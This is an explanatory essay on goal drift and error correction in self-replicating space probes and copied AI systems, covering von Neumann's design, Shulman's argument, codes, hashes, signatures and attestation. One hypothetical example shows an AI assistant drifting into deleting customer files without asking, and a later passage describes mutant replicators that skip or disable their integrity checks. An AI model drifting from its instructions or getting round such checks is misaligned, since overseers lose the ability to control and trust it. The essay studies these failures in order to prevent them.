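# Goal drift and error correction in self-replicating AI copies and probes

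## What is copied, what can change, and why it matters

A self-replicating machine builds a working copy of itself, which can then build further copies. Scientists have worked on the theory of such machines since the 1940s. The best-known example is a hypothetical space probe that would travel to another star, mine rock and ice there, and build more probes to send onward. Some of the same questions already apply to AI systems, because an AI system is essentially a computer file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can copy it.

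Both are *replicators*, meaning things that make copies of themselves. A replicator's *blueprint* is the stored data that it copies and builds from, including the data that fixes its goals. For a present-day AI system, the blueprint is mostly the weights, a very long list of numbers, adjusted in training, that determines how the system responds to any input. The rest is the program that runs the weights, the operator's standing instructions and often notes that the system keeps between tasks. *Goal drift* is any change in what a replicator pursues, over time or across copies, whatever the cause.

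### Von Neumann's tape and Tipler's probes

By 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann had a general design for a machine that reproduces. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of the subject, describes its three units. A building unit reads a tape and builds whatever machine the tape describes in code. A copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes the whole assembly, the assembly produces a second assembly with its own copy of the tape.

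Von Neumann's machine uses its tape twice, first as instructions for building the new machine and then as marks to copy without interpreting them. This avoids the need for a description that contains itself, which would never end. It also matters for goals, because a machine passes an altered mark on its tape to every descendant, but not a dent in its casing. Von Neumann wanted machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" because he hoped that their descendants could take on harder problems. But heritable changes are a risk for a probe that uses his design and is meant to keep its orders for a million years.

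In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found no evidence that von Neumann applied the idea to space travel. They credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first proposal in the scientific literature, in 1974. Arbib was already asking, "What if they start to mutate?" Freitas followed in 1980 with an engineering study of a 443-ton seed factory that would double itself in about 54 years and then build probes of 107,000 tons each, excluding fuel. Its central computer would have six redundant data caches to protect the machine's description of itself.

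The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous, also in 1980. He expected any species that took up interstellar communication to build a self-replicating constructor eventually, according to *More Recent Developments*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history. The attraction was that a civilization would pay for only the first few probes, and the rest would follow "with no further expense to the original species". Centauri Dreams (2026), a site about interstellar flight, reproduces the passage. Tipler thought the probes could fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Since nobody has seen one, he concluded that no other technological species exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman attacked this inference in 1983. The argument is still in use, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) takes up the same waves of probes.

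No self-replicating probe exists, so claims about what probes would do over thousands of generations rest on theory and on comparisons with software and living things. Researchers have built physical replicators in laboratories, but these assemble copies from ready-made blocks or robot modules in specially prepared surroundings. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, called a real probe "well beyond our current capabilities", whereas Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, regards self-replication as a near-term capability for humanity. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, doubts this because of closure, the fraction of its own parts that a machine can make. NASA's 1980 study assumed 90 to 96 percent closure, but the remaining parts, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and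 sensors, are the hardest to make.

### Why the goals would have to last

In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, described two civilizations racing to colonize an empty universe. They start at about the same time and from neighbouring places. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into great numbers of people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Locusts seem bound to win nearly everything, because the Eudaimonians can't use the same resources for both good lives and the next wave of probes.

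Shulman replies that the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until their probes reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start creating the lives they care about. Until then, the goal is just a little extra data for each probe to carry. A probe already needs an enormous library for navigation and manufacturing, and Shulman guesses that instructions about what to do afterwards would enlarge it by something like a billionth and slow the probe by far less. This tiny handicap also has limited time to add up, because the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach. If the two sides split the accessible universe evenly and without waste, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

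This plan requires probes that behave like Locusts for billions of years and then stop. An early commenter on the post said that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That is true, provided that the program survives until the end. Shulman argues in one short paragraph that computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes (extra data, added by rule, from which a machine can restore damaged data exactly), and that these make substantive mutation "many orders of magnitude less likely than in Earthly life". Another commenter listed the absence of mutation in the goal systems among the assumptions that the argument still had to justify.

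Drift threatens the Eudaimonians more than the Locusts. A Locust probe that loses its drive to expand falls behind and leaves few descendants, so competition removes that kind of change. A Eudaimonian probe that loses its instructions about good lives still flies and builds as well as before, so nothing would reveal the loss for most of the race. Good lives are a *costly value*, a goal whose pursuit uses resources that could have gone into making more copies. A probe that postpones pursuing it carries the goal for a long time without acting on it.

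In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence would make possible institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By artificial general intelligence they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They see this durability as a danger as well as an opportunity. The methods that could protect basic human rights for that long would work equally well for badly chosen values.

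### Three sources of change

A *copying error* is a difference between the blueprint of a copy and that of its parent. Suppose a probe's orders are to build four copies and then explore. Written as eight binary digits, the number four is 00000100. If radiation flips the first digit while the file is being copied, the number becomes 10000100, which is 132. The new probe will build 132 copies before it explores, and so will its descendants, because they inherit the altered file. Most random flips would do nothing or cripple the machine, but the troubling ones leave a working probe with different aims. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) likens the outcome to cancer, with mutated probes filling the galaxy and perhaps destroying what the healthy ones were sent to find.

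A *construction error* is a physical fault in a new machine whose blueprint is intact. Cutting, soldering and welding all have limited accuracy, so a probe can depart from its plan, as Kowald points out, "without a single bit being changed". Suppose a probe has orders not to mine any world that bears life, but the factory mounts its life detector slightly out of line. The probe then detects no life on any world and mines an inhabited one. This is arguably a mistake and not a change of goal, but the harm to the inhabitants is the same. Construction errors can also pass from one generation to the next. If a faulty lathe makes the parts for the next lathe, the next generation starts out worse than the last, even though the blueprint is still perfect.

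*Learned drift* is a change of goals that results from correctly processing new information, without any copying or construction error. Two copies of an AI assistant might start with identical weights and identical instructions to ask before deleting a customer's files, and each might keep notes on what it learns. If one serves an office where people complain about every question and thank it for speed, its notes may after some months favour going ahead without asking. *AGI and Lock-in* explains why this kind of drift may be hard to rule out. Humans, the only general intelligence available to study, seem to store their values in a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems are built similarly, new experience could shift their values too. An AI system might instead hold its goals in a separate component that learning doesn't change.

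Whether descendants inherit what a replicator has learned depends on what gets copied. Von Neumann's machine copies the tape it received, so its offspring don't inherit what it has learned. In the 1970s Richard Laing developed a simple model of a machine that reproduces by inspecting its own body. According to *More Recent Developments*, this machine passes on changes acquired during its life. An AI agent that copies its weights but not its notes resembles von Neumann's machine. If it also passes on its notes, it resembles Laing's.

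Writers on probes have tended to worry about one source of change and treat the others as settled. Kowald argues that construction errors would stop every wave of probes, yet assumes in the same paper that probes "will never change their minds or question their mission". In a paragraph from 2012, Shulman considers only copying error.

### Total copies and lineage depth

*Lineage depth* is the number of successive copyings of the blueprint between the original and a given copy. It can stay small even when the population is huge. If the number of probes doubles each generation, starting from one, it passes 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy, in the 37th generation. No probe is then more than 37 copyings from the original. Ellery describes, and rejects, a calculation in which probes consume the galaxy and reach a total of about 10<sup>47</sup> in only 150 generations.

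In Kowald's calculations, neighbouring stars are 5 light-years apart. A lineage of probes that stops to replicate at every star would get only 185 light-years from home in 37 generations, and would need 20,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. Designers could cut that to 200 by having each probe travel 500 light-years before it replicates.

Depth governs how much change can pile up along one line. If each generation lost a hundredth of one percent of some quality, and nothing restored it, the loss would be under half a percent after 37 generations and about 86 percent after 20,000. The total number of copies governs something else, namely whether a *mutant*, a replicator with a changed trait that its own copies inherit, ever appears at all. Write *u* for the mutation rate, the chance that one copying yields a viable mutant of the kind in question. After *d* successive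 copyings, the chance that a given line is still free of such mutations is

(1 − *u*)<sup>*d*</sup>

while *N* copyings across the whole population produce on average *uN* new mutants. Take a rate of one in a billion, purely for illustration. A probe at depth 37 then has about one chance in 27 million of carrying a mutation, and a probe at depth 20,000 about one in 50,000. Almost every probe is faithful. But 100 billion copyings would still yield around 100 new mutants, and the chance of getting none is negligible.

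AI systems can have a huge number of copies but almost no depth. If a company starts a million copies from one master file, they are all at depth one, and a fault that arises in one of them is not passed on. Depth grows only when copies make copies, for example when an agent duplicates itself from its current state and the duplicate does the same. Probes might also have shallow lineages, because a probe that cannot make its own chips has to carry a supply. Marinko (2026), in *What the Comments Taught Me*, observes that the number of generations is then the stock divided by what each copy uses.

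### The argument that goals would survive

The case for stability has seven premises and draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, Shulman's post and Ellery's defence of probes.

1. Data can hold a goal. This need not mean a list of rules. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing whole minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that have studied their founders' wishes at length, which could then judge cases that nobody foresaw.
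2. Machines can copy data without error, or so nearly so that a mistake is extremely unlikely even over billions of years.
3. Checks can catch a bad copy before it does harm or makes copies of its own. Ellery proposes several layers of error detection and correction.
4. Factories can build machines true to plan, generation after generation. Here Ellery relies on precise measurement and calibration.
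5. Identical copies keep identical goals. Either learning leaves the goals alone, or the system can undo the effect, for instance by returning copies to a tested earlier state or by putting hard decisions to fresh copies of the original.
6. Without heritable variation there is no selection. Nils Aall Barricelli, who ran the first experiments in computer evolution in 1953, took self-reproduction and heritable mutation to be the bare necessities of a Darwinian process. Take away the mutation, and competition among replicators has nothing to favour.
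7. The *faithful lineage*, meaning the line of copies that still has the original goals, can contain the rare mutant that slips through. *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a dominant institution whose loyal AI systems far outnumber any others.

If all seven premises hold, replicators could carry their makers' goals through any number of copies and across any distance they can travel. Premises 1 to 3 address copying error, premise 4 addresses construction error, and premise 5 addresses learned drift. Preventing one of these does not make up for failing to prevent another. Flawless copying cannot restore goals that have shifted through experience, and if the new goals have entered the blueprint, it will preserve them. Premise 7 matters only when an earlier safeguard has failed, but with enough copies that could happen many times, in places many light-years apart.

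## Copying a goal without error

The case for stability starts from the premises that data can hold a goal (premise 1) and that machines can copy data with almost no chance of a mistake (premise 2). Much of the evidence already exists, because engineers have protected data on computers and spacecraft for decades.

### Rules, weights and stored minds

A short written rule is easy to store but can be hard to apply. "Do not mine a world that bears life" takes up 280 bits as plain text. A probe might find a world with fossils and nothing alive, or one with crystals that copy themselves, and the rule would not settle either case. *AGI and Lock-in* similarly argues that the Bible's authors still influence the world because they could write, but that they recorded too little for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology.

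A stored mind could settle such cases. If it were an AI system rather than an emulated founder, it could discuss borderline cases with the founders beforehand and keep a large amount of data about them to predict their answers. *AGI and Lock-in* expects this to work for goals as different as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion. It would not work for every goal, since some people value not having their values fixed forever.

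The weights of a present-day AI system are also data, so a machine can store them exactly. How much of a replicator's blueprint needs protection depends on where its goals are stored. If they are in a separate component, the replicator could give that one file extra protection. If they are mixed in with everything else the system has learned, it has to protect all the weights and the program that runs them, because the same weights could produce different behaviour in a different program.

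Exact storage also preserves any unintended goal that training produced. Formation Research, an organisation that studies how harmful arrangements could become permanent, accepts that digital systems could preserve values without error. It therefore suggests introducing errors into a system that has locked in something bad, for example by adding random noise to its weights. It acknowledges that the noise would probably make the system worse at everything else too.

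Error correction needs data limited to separate values, such as 0 and 1. If a memory cell drifts from 0 to 0.1, it can still be recognized as a 0, but if 0.1 were also a permitted value, there would be no sign of damage. Most replicators could probably meet this requirement, since almost all AI systems today use discrete numbers and a digital computer can imitate an analogue one to any precision. One design meets it only in part. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben) describes a self-replicating machine for the Moon that would 3D-print its controllers as analogue circuits with fixed connection strengths, but store the printing instructions in digital magnetic memory. A badly printed circuit would then be a construction error, and the next machine would still inherit the correct instructions.

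### Voting and Hamming's code

The simplest protection is to keep several copies of every bit and take a majority vote. The vote still comes out right if one of three copies is wrong, or ten of 21. Spacecraft commonly use voting for safety-critical functions, and Ellery and Eiben suggest that a replicator carry five copies of its blueprint, following the fivefold redundancy of the Space Shuttle's computers.

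Voting is expensive, since even the weakest version triples the storage. Richard Hamming, who was fed up with an unreliable punched-card reader at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a cheaper method in 1950. It relies on what engineers now call the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings of equal length differ. The strings 0100 and 1100 are at distance 1. If both are valid orders, a single flip turns one into the other and leaves no trace. A code avoids this by using only some of the possible strings and keeping them well apart. If any two valid strings differ in at least *d* positions, a decoder that picks the nearest valid string can repair up to *t* errors, provided that

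*d* ≥ 2*t* + 1

Hamming's (7,4) code stores four data bits in a string of seven. The data bits go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Each check bit belongs to a group:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The encoder sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones. For example, if a probe has orders to build four copies of itself, the encoder starts with 0100, the number four in binary. Check 1 covers the data bits 0, 1 and 0, so its bit is 1. Check 2 covers 0, 0 and 0, so its bit is 0. Check 4 covers 1, 0 and 0, so its bit is 1. The stored string is 1001100.

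Suppose radiation flips position 3, and the string becomes 1011100. Without the check bits, the machine would read the order as 1100, or twelve copies. But the groups of checks 1 and 2 each contain an odd number of ones, while the group of check 4 is still even. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 1 + 2 = 3, which is the position of the error, so the machine flips that bit back. The same sum works for every position because the code assigns each one to a different combination of checks.

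The valid strings in this code differ in at least 3 positions, so it can repair one error but not two. If positions 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail, and their sum points to position 6, which was correct. The machine flips that bit too and ends up with 1011010, a valid string that means ten. All the checks now pass, so the code can no longer detect the error, and the probe builds ten copies.

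### Reed-Solomon codes and Shannon's limit

A stronger code makes such accidents extremely rare. CCSDS's *TM Synchronization and Channel Coding* (2020), a guide from the committee that sets data standards for space agencies, describes the Reed-Solomon code that many spacecraft use. Each block has 223 eight-bit data symbols and 32 eight-bit check symbols, which add only about 15 percent to the data.

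Two points determine a straight line, so if someone sends five points from one line and only four of the received points line up, the fifth is wrong. A Reed-Solomon block applies the same principle to 255 symbols, which are points on a curve that any 223 of them determine. Two different curves of this kind can agree in at most 222 places, so any two different valid blocks differ in at least 33 symbols. By Hamming's rule, the decoder can therefore repair any 16 wrong symbols.

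A symbol counts as one error whether one of its bits is wrong or all eight are, so the code works well against bursts of damage. Spacecraft also interleave their blocks, for instance by sending one symbol from each of five blocks in turn. A burst that ruins 80 symbols in a row then damages only 16 in each block, and the decoder can correct them all.

If a block has more than 16 bad symbols, the decoder nearly always finds no valid block close enough and reports a failure. CCSDS puts the chance that it picks a wrong block at less than 1/16!, or about one in 20 trillion. A replicator that receives a failure report can fetch another copy of the block or avoid building from the damaged one.

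In 1948, Claude Shannon had already proved how little redundancy reliable storage or transmission requires. His theorem concerns a noisy channel, which can be a radio link or simply a memory chip left alone for a year. Suppose that each bit has the same chance *f* of flipping, independently of the others. The channel's capacity *C* is then

*C* = 1 − *H*(*f*), where *H*(*f*) = *f* log<sub>2</sub>(1/*f*) + (1 − *f*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − *f*))

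*H* is the binary entropy function, which measures how much uncertainty the flips create per bit (MacKay, 2003). The rate *R* of a code is the share of stored bits that carry data. Shannon's theorem states that for any *R* < *C* and any *ε* > 0, some code of rate *R* with long enough blocks has a chance of error below *ε*. Codes with rates above *C* cannot make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

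Shannon's theorem was surprising because near-perfect reliability had seemed to require near-infinite redundancy. Myllymäki and Tirri (2005), in *Three Concepts*, give the example of disks that get one bit in ten wrong. Storing one disk's worth of data with an error rate of 10<sup>−15</sup> takes 60 such disks with simple repetition, but by Shannon's theorem two are enough. Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to build them, but engineers have since built codes that come close to the theoretical limit. One of the codes in the CCSDS guide needs a signal less than 1 decibel stronger than the theoretical minimum for its rate.

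### A trillion bits and 100 billion copyings

Suppose that a blueprint has 10<sup>12</sup> bits, about as many as 60 billion weights of 16 bits each. Stored data decays even when nobody is copying it, so at regular intervals the replicator reads all its stored copies, takes a vote on every bit and writes the winning value back. Let each bit in each stored copy have one chance in 1,000 of going wrong between repairs. That is far worse than ordinary memory. With 21 stored copies, the vote on a bit fails if 11 or more are wrong, and the binomial formula gives the chance of this as

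Σ<sub>*k*=11</sub><sup>21</sup> (21 choose *k*) × 0.001<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.999<sup>21−*k*</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup>

Nearly all of this comes from the first term. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 copies out of 21, and the chance that any particular 11 are all wrong is 10<sup>−33</sup>. The table shows the results for other numbers of stored copies, assuming one vote per copying.

| Stored copies | Chance that the vote on a bit fails | Expected wrong bits in one blueprint | Expected wrong bits in 10<sup>11</sup> copyings |
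|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 3 million | 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.00046 | 46 million |
| 21 | 3.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.000035 |
| 23 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−30</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.00000013 |

With 21 copies, a civilization could fill the galaxy with 100 billion probes and have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of even one wrong bit in any of them. Using 23 copies takes about 10 percent more storage and cuts the expected errors by a factor of about 260. If a probe repairs its memory 1,000 times between copyings, there are 1,000 times as many chances for a vote to fail. The expected errors with 23 copies would then be about four times those with 21 copies and a single vote, and using 25 copies would easily make up the difference.

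A Reed-Solomon code could give the same protection with much less storage. At this error rate, a block contains about two bad symbols on average, and the chance of more than 16, which would put it beyond repair, is about 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. Only about one blueprint in 40 would contain such a block. Nine full copies and a vote would do worse than this single coded copy. If the replicator kept three coded copies, it would lose a block only when all three versions failed, and the chance of that happening anywhere in 100 billion copyings is less than one in 100 billion. The decoder would still have a small risk of producing a wrong block, but comparing the three copies would normally expose the error. The total storage would be about three and a half times the size of the blueprint, compared with 21 times for voting. Shannon's limit is lower still. With one bit in 1,000 going wrong, *C* is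 about 0.989, so in principle 1.2 percent of extra data is enough.

All of this depends on regular repair. If the replicator with 21 copies misses 100 repairs in a row, about 9 percent of the bits in each copy will be wrong, and a vote among the copies will get about 500,000 bits of the blueprint wrong. Regular repair over the same period would have left an expected 3.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> wrong bits. After 1,000 missed repairs, the vote would fail on about a quarter of all bits, and no code could recover much. A probe that lies dormant between the stars for thousands of years therefore needs enough power and working equipment to keep repairing its memory.

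### Storage for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much longer a petabyte of data (8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits) would have to be for its chance of an error over a billion years to fall below 1 percent. The reply, which *AGI and Lock-in* now links to, starts from an error rate for computer memory of 3.7 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per byte per month, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> per bit per day. In the reply's scheme, the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

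An unprotected bit would have a 0.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years without an error. With three copies of each bit, nearly every bit would survive, but a million or more of the bits in a petabyte would still be wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99 percent chance of surviving intact. The reply then places the data at five sites to guard against earthquakes and accidental deletion. If each site has a 0.1 percent chance per day of losing its data, and somebody restores it within a day, the chance that at least one site is working throughout the billion years is about 99.96 percent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

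The reply takes its error rate from a programmers' forum, so the exact percentages mean little. But the number of copies needed is not very sensitive to the rate. If radiation in space made errors 1,000 times more common, five copies would leave about 100,000 errors in the petabyte, but seven would reduce the expected number to 0.005.

The assumption about upkeep is more demanding. No known storage device would last a billion years untouched, so the estimate relies on a civilization that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware. A probe would have to do this for itself. The discussion also raised the worry that a civilization that devotes 96 percent of its storage to redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. The reply was that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would need this much redundancy. A self-replicating probe would have to protect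 its whole blueprint, but a Reed-Solomon code could do this without much extra storage.

Engineers' current targets for copying errors are much less strict than a galaxy-wide fleet would need. Ellery and Eiben report that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in 10<sup>9</sup> and would like one in 10<sup>15</sup> for a population of up to a million replicators. With a blueprint of 10<sup>12</sup> bits, even the better rate would produce about 1,000 faulty copies among a million machines, and 100 million in 100 billion copyings. They acknowledge that error correction may only slow evolution in a growing population, but note that designers can nest codes inside one another to reach any error rate they like, though this takes more memory. If a fleet can expect far less than one error in its whole history, it hardly matters whether error correction stops evolution or only slows it.

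### Errors in real machines

These calculations assume that errors are independent. Field data suggest that errors are rare but tend to cluster. *AGI and Lock-in* describes independence as a fair assumption for small hardware errors, but that seems too optimistic.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper on how computers save data, collects several field studies. In 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes to 3,000 computers over six months and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data, a little over one part in a billion. The 500 errors occurred on only 100 of the computers, whereas randomly distributed errors would have affected about 460. A study of 1.53 million disk drives at the storage company NetApp, published in 2008, found more than 400,000 cases over 41 months in which data no longer matched its checksum, a number computed from the data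 when it was stored. The drives' controllers missed 30,000 of these, and only scrubbing, a routine that reads all the stored data to look for damage, found them. One class of drives had ten times the error rate of another, so a designer who puts every copy on the same model of drive may give them all the same weakness.

Processors can also get a calculation wrong without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Codes in the memory chips don't catch an error made while the processor is working on the data, because the processor stores the wrong result with valid check bits. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives a figure from Meta of about one affected machine in 1,000, and an expected rate of one event every one to two weeks in large AI training runs. Failures that stop the work are far more common. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it had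 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Interruptions delay training, but the engineers notice them and restart from a saved state.

Newer hardware still produces silent errors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) warns that heat, heavy workloads and the large number of devices make them more likely. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta's engineers list silent corruption among the faults they encountered when they began training on AMD's MI350X chips. As they fixed these faults, the rate of failed training runs fell by more than half from its peak. Models they trained on both AMD and NVIDIA chips ended up within 0.3 percent of each other on the standard measure of training error.

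That is reassuring about the models' general quality, but it is little evidence of exact preservation. An error during training also differs from a copying error because no finished original exists yet for comparison. Any effect the error has on the weights becomes part of the original, and every later copy will preserve it.

Bits within a single processor do not fail independently either. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of tests in which researchers introduced faults into the logic gates of a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI systems. When a fault flipped bits in a result, it usually flipped more than one. Hamming's (7,4) code would often fail to correct such errors, but a Reed-Solomon code with interleaving can correct many of them.

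### When all the copies fail together

Clustering matters most when it affects several stored copies at once. Suppose that one machine in 1,000 is faulty, as at Meta. If a designer keeps all 21 copies on one machine and lets it count the votes, the chance that this machine is faulty is one in 1,000, and adding copies won't reduce it. If the copies are on 21 machines that fail independently, the chance that a majority are faulty is 3.5 × 10<sup>−28</sup>, as in the worked example.

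In general, let *c* be the chance per copying of a shared fault that changes most of the stored copies in the same way. The chance of a bad blueprint is then roughly

*c* + *P*<sub>vote</sub>

where *P*<sub>vote</sub> is the chance that independent errors outvote the truth somewhere in the blueprint. With 21 copies, *P*<sub>vote</sub> is 3.5 × 10<sup>−16</sup>. If *c* is only one in a billion, 100 billion copyings will produce about 100 bad blueprints, and adding copies will not reduce that number at all.

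A shared fault can be as simple as one flipped bit. Suppose a probe reads its 21 copies, takes the vote correctly and holds the result in working memory while it writes 21 new copies for its offspring. If a bit flips in working memory before the writing starts, all 21 new copies will contain the same error. Every later vote will be unanimous, so the error correction will preserve the error. The probe could instead copy each stored version separately, so that one flip spoils only one version. It could also compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the parent's file and the offspring's before starting the new machine.

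Some accidents defeat any safeguard inside a single device. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and affects all its bits at once. The remedy is to store copies of the data in many distant places and replace them one at a time as they are damaged. Large accidents are also less of a threat to goals than they might seem, because they usually break the machine and so tend to be noticeable. A probe smashed by a rock can't make copies of itself, so it can't pass on an altered goal.

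An institution with computers on several continents can easily keep its copies of a goal far apart. This is harder for a lone probe, which carries all its copies in one hull and may be so far from the nearest other probe that a radio signal takes years to arrive. Separation protects only against local causes of error. If every site runs the same repair program and that program mishandles a rare pattern of bits, every site will make the same change to its copy, and comparing the copies will not reveal the error.

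## Checking a copy and trusting the checker

A replicator whose stored copies all contain the same error needs something independent to compare them with. Premise 3, that checks can catch a bad copy in time, depends on such comparisons.

Detecting an error takes less extra data than correcting one, because the machine only has to determine that something has changed. It can then reject that copy instead of building from it. If probes scrap one offspring in a thousand, the fleet grows only very slightly more slowly, but a single changed offspring that goes undetected could start a lineage with different goals.

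### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the string. A probe could compute the hash of its offspring's blueprint, compare it with the hash its makers computed before launch, and start the new machine only if the two match.

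After random damage, the new hash is effectively a random string. The chance that it happens to equal the correct one is

2<sup>−256</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−77</sup>

Even if all 100 billion probes in a galaxy-wide fleet received damaged blueprints, the chance that any would pass the hash check is about 10<sup>−66</sup>. A 32-bit checksum would let about 23 through. Damage to the stored hash is fairly harmless because it makes the probe reject a good copy rather than accept a bad one.

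A stored hash doesn't protect against a forger who can rewrite both the file and the hash, because the forger can compute a new hash for the altered file. Digital signatures guard against this. The makers generate a private key and a matching public key, and use the private key to compute a signature from the blueprint's hash. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key should be infeasible. The probes carry only the public key, and the makers can keep the private key at home or destroy it.

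Remote attestation is meant to let a machine prove to a distant party what software it has loaded, because a valid signature on a file doesn't show that the machine is running that file. A small security chip hashes each program before it starts and keeps a record of the hashes. The distant party sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number together with the record, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer.

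On Earth, the chip's manufacturer vouches for it, but a self-replicating probe that makes its own chips has no outside manufacturer to do this. The parent probe builds the chip and installs the key, so a parent that has gone wrong could give its offspring a chip that signs false records.

| Check | What a pass shows | Against accidents | Against a forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash stored with the file | The file matches the stored hash | Strong | None, if the forger can replace the hash |
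| Digital signature | The holder of the private key approved this exact file | Strong | Strong, unless the forger steals the key, breaks the scheme or replaces the public key |
| Remote attestation | The machine loaded this software | Strong, if the chip works | Strong, unless the forger controls the chip or alters the software after loading |

### Designs that make every mutation fatal

Tipler answered fears of mutant probes by arguing that engineers, unlike evolution, can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, suggests that such restrictions could make every mutated probe stillborn, and that "a simple checksum might suffice". Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that works as an activation key. If the number is wrong, further construction stops, or the machine marks itself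 for disposal or destroys itself, though self-destruct codes can backfire.

Freitas and Merkle also want small changes to a design to make the machine fail reliably. Many engineered machines are brittle in this way, but AI systems are not. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits, and the model still works almost as well. An activation key would make an AI system's blueprint artificially brittle, since even a change too small to affect performance would stop the copy from starting.

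The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed another method in its 2000 guidelines. A device that carries the instructions for its own manufacture should encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Not all encryption does this. In some common modes, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips only one bit of the decrypted file, and in others it scrambles only a short block. The method requires a mode in which every bit of the output depends on every bit of the input. A single flipped bit would then change about half the bits in the blueprint, and nothing could build a working machine from the result.

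Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed the proposal favourably in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). A reader asked why a checksum or hash that needs little computation wouldn't work just as well. Another replied that a mutant with a broken checker might still work, while one with a broken decryption routine could not read its own instructions. This seems to be the main advantage of encryption.

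The method works only if the parent copies the encrypted file unchanged and decrypts it just for building, much as von Neumann's machine copies its tape without interpreting it. A bit that flips after decryption may then spoil one machine, but the offspring still inherits the correct file. If the parent instead re-encrypted the decrypted version for its offspring, it would encrypt the error too, and every descendant would inherit a valid file with the wrong contents.

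Another reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that having to decrypt the instructions constantly is "a substantial competitive handicap", and that an encrypted replicator can't adapt to pathogens or new surroundings. The reader expected this to lead people to build replicators that evolve. For a probe that takes years to build its offspring, the decryption time is negligible, since a trillion bits take about two minutes at one gigabyte per second. It could matter more for Yudkowsky's imaginary nanodevice, which copies itself every 1,000 seconds and would presumably have a tiny processor. The objection about adaptation is harder to answer, because the design is meant to prevent adaptation.

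A mutant is unlikely to escape encryption by accident, because it would need an unencrypted blueprint and a machine that reads one at the same time, but an engineer could arrange this deliberately. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the guidelines, concedes that a determined and sophisticated adversary can get around most built-in controls. Jacobstein also describes a broadcast architecture, in which machines store no instructions and receive them in encrypted form from a transmitter. This would suit AI copies in a data centre better than probes light-years from any transmitter, because the copies could all load their weights from one master file.

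### A checker that fails or disappears

A replicator could function without any of these safeguards except the decryption routine. Radiation might leave the circuit that compares hashes stuck on "match". A mutant that skips the check would work as well as before, or slightly better, since it would save time and never scrap an offspring.

*The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, describes a regress in which whatever corrects errors is a physical system with errors of its own, so it seems to need another corrector. It cites a 2005 study of triple voting on a type of reconfigurable chip, in which up to 13 percent of radiation-induced upsets could escape the vote because they corrupted the memory that defined the chip's circuits.

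The problem is worse when a faulty parent builds its offspring's checker. In the essay's example, a parent's sensor overstates every measurement by 1 percent, and the parent calibrates its offspring's sensor to match. The offspring then makes parts of the wrong size and reports them as correct.

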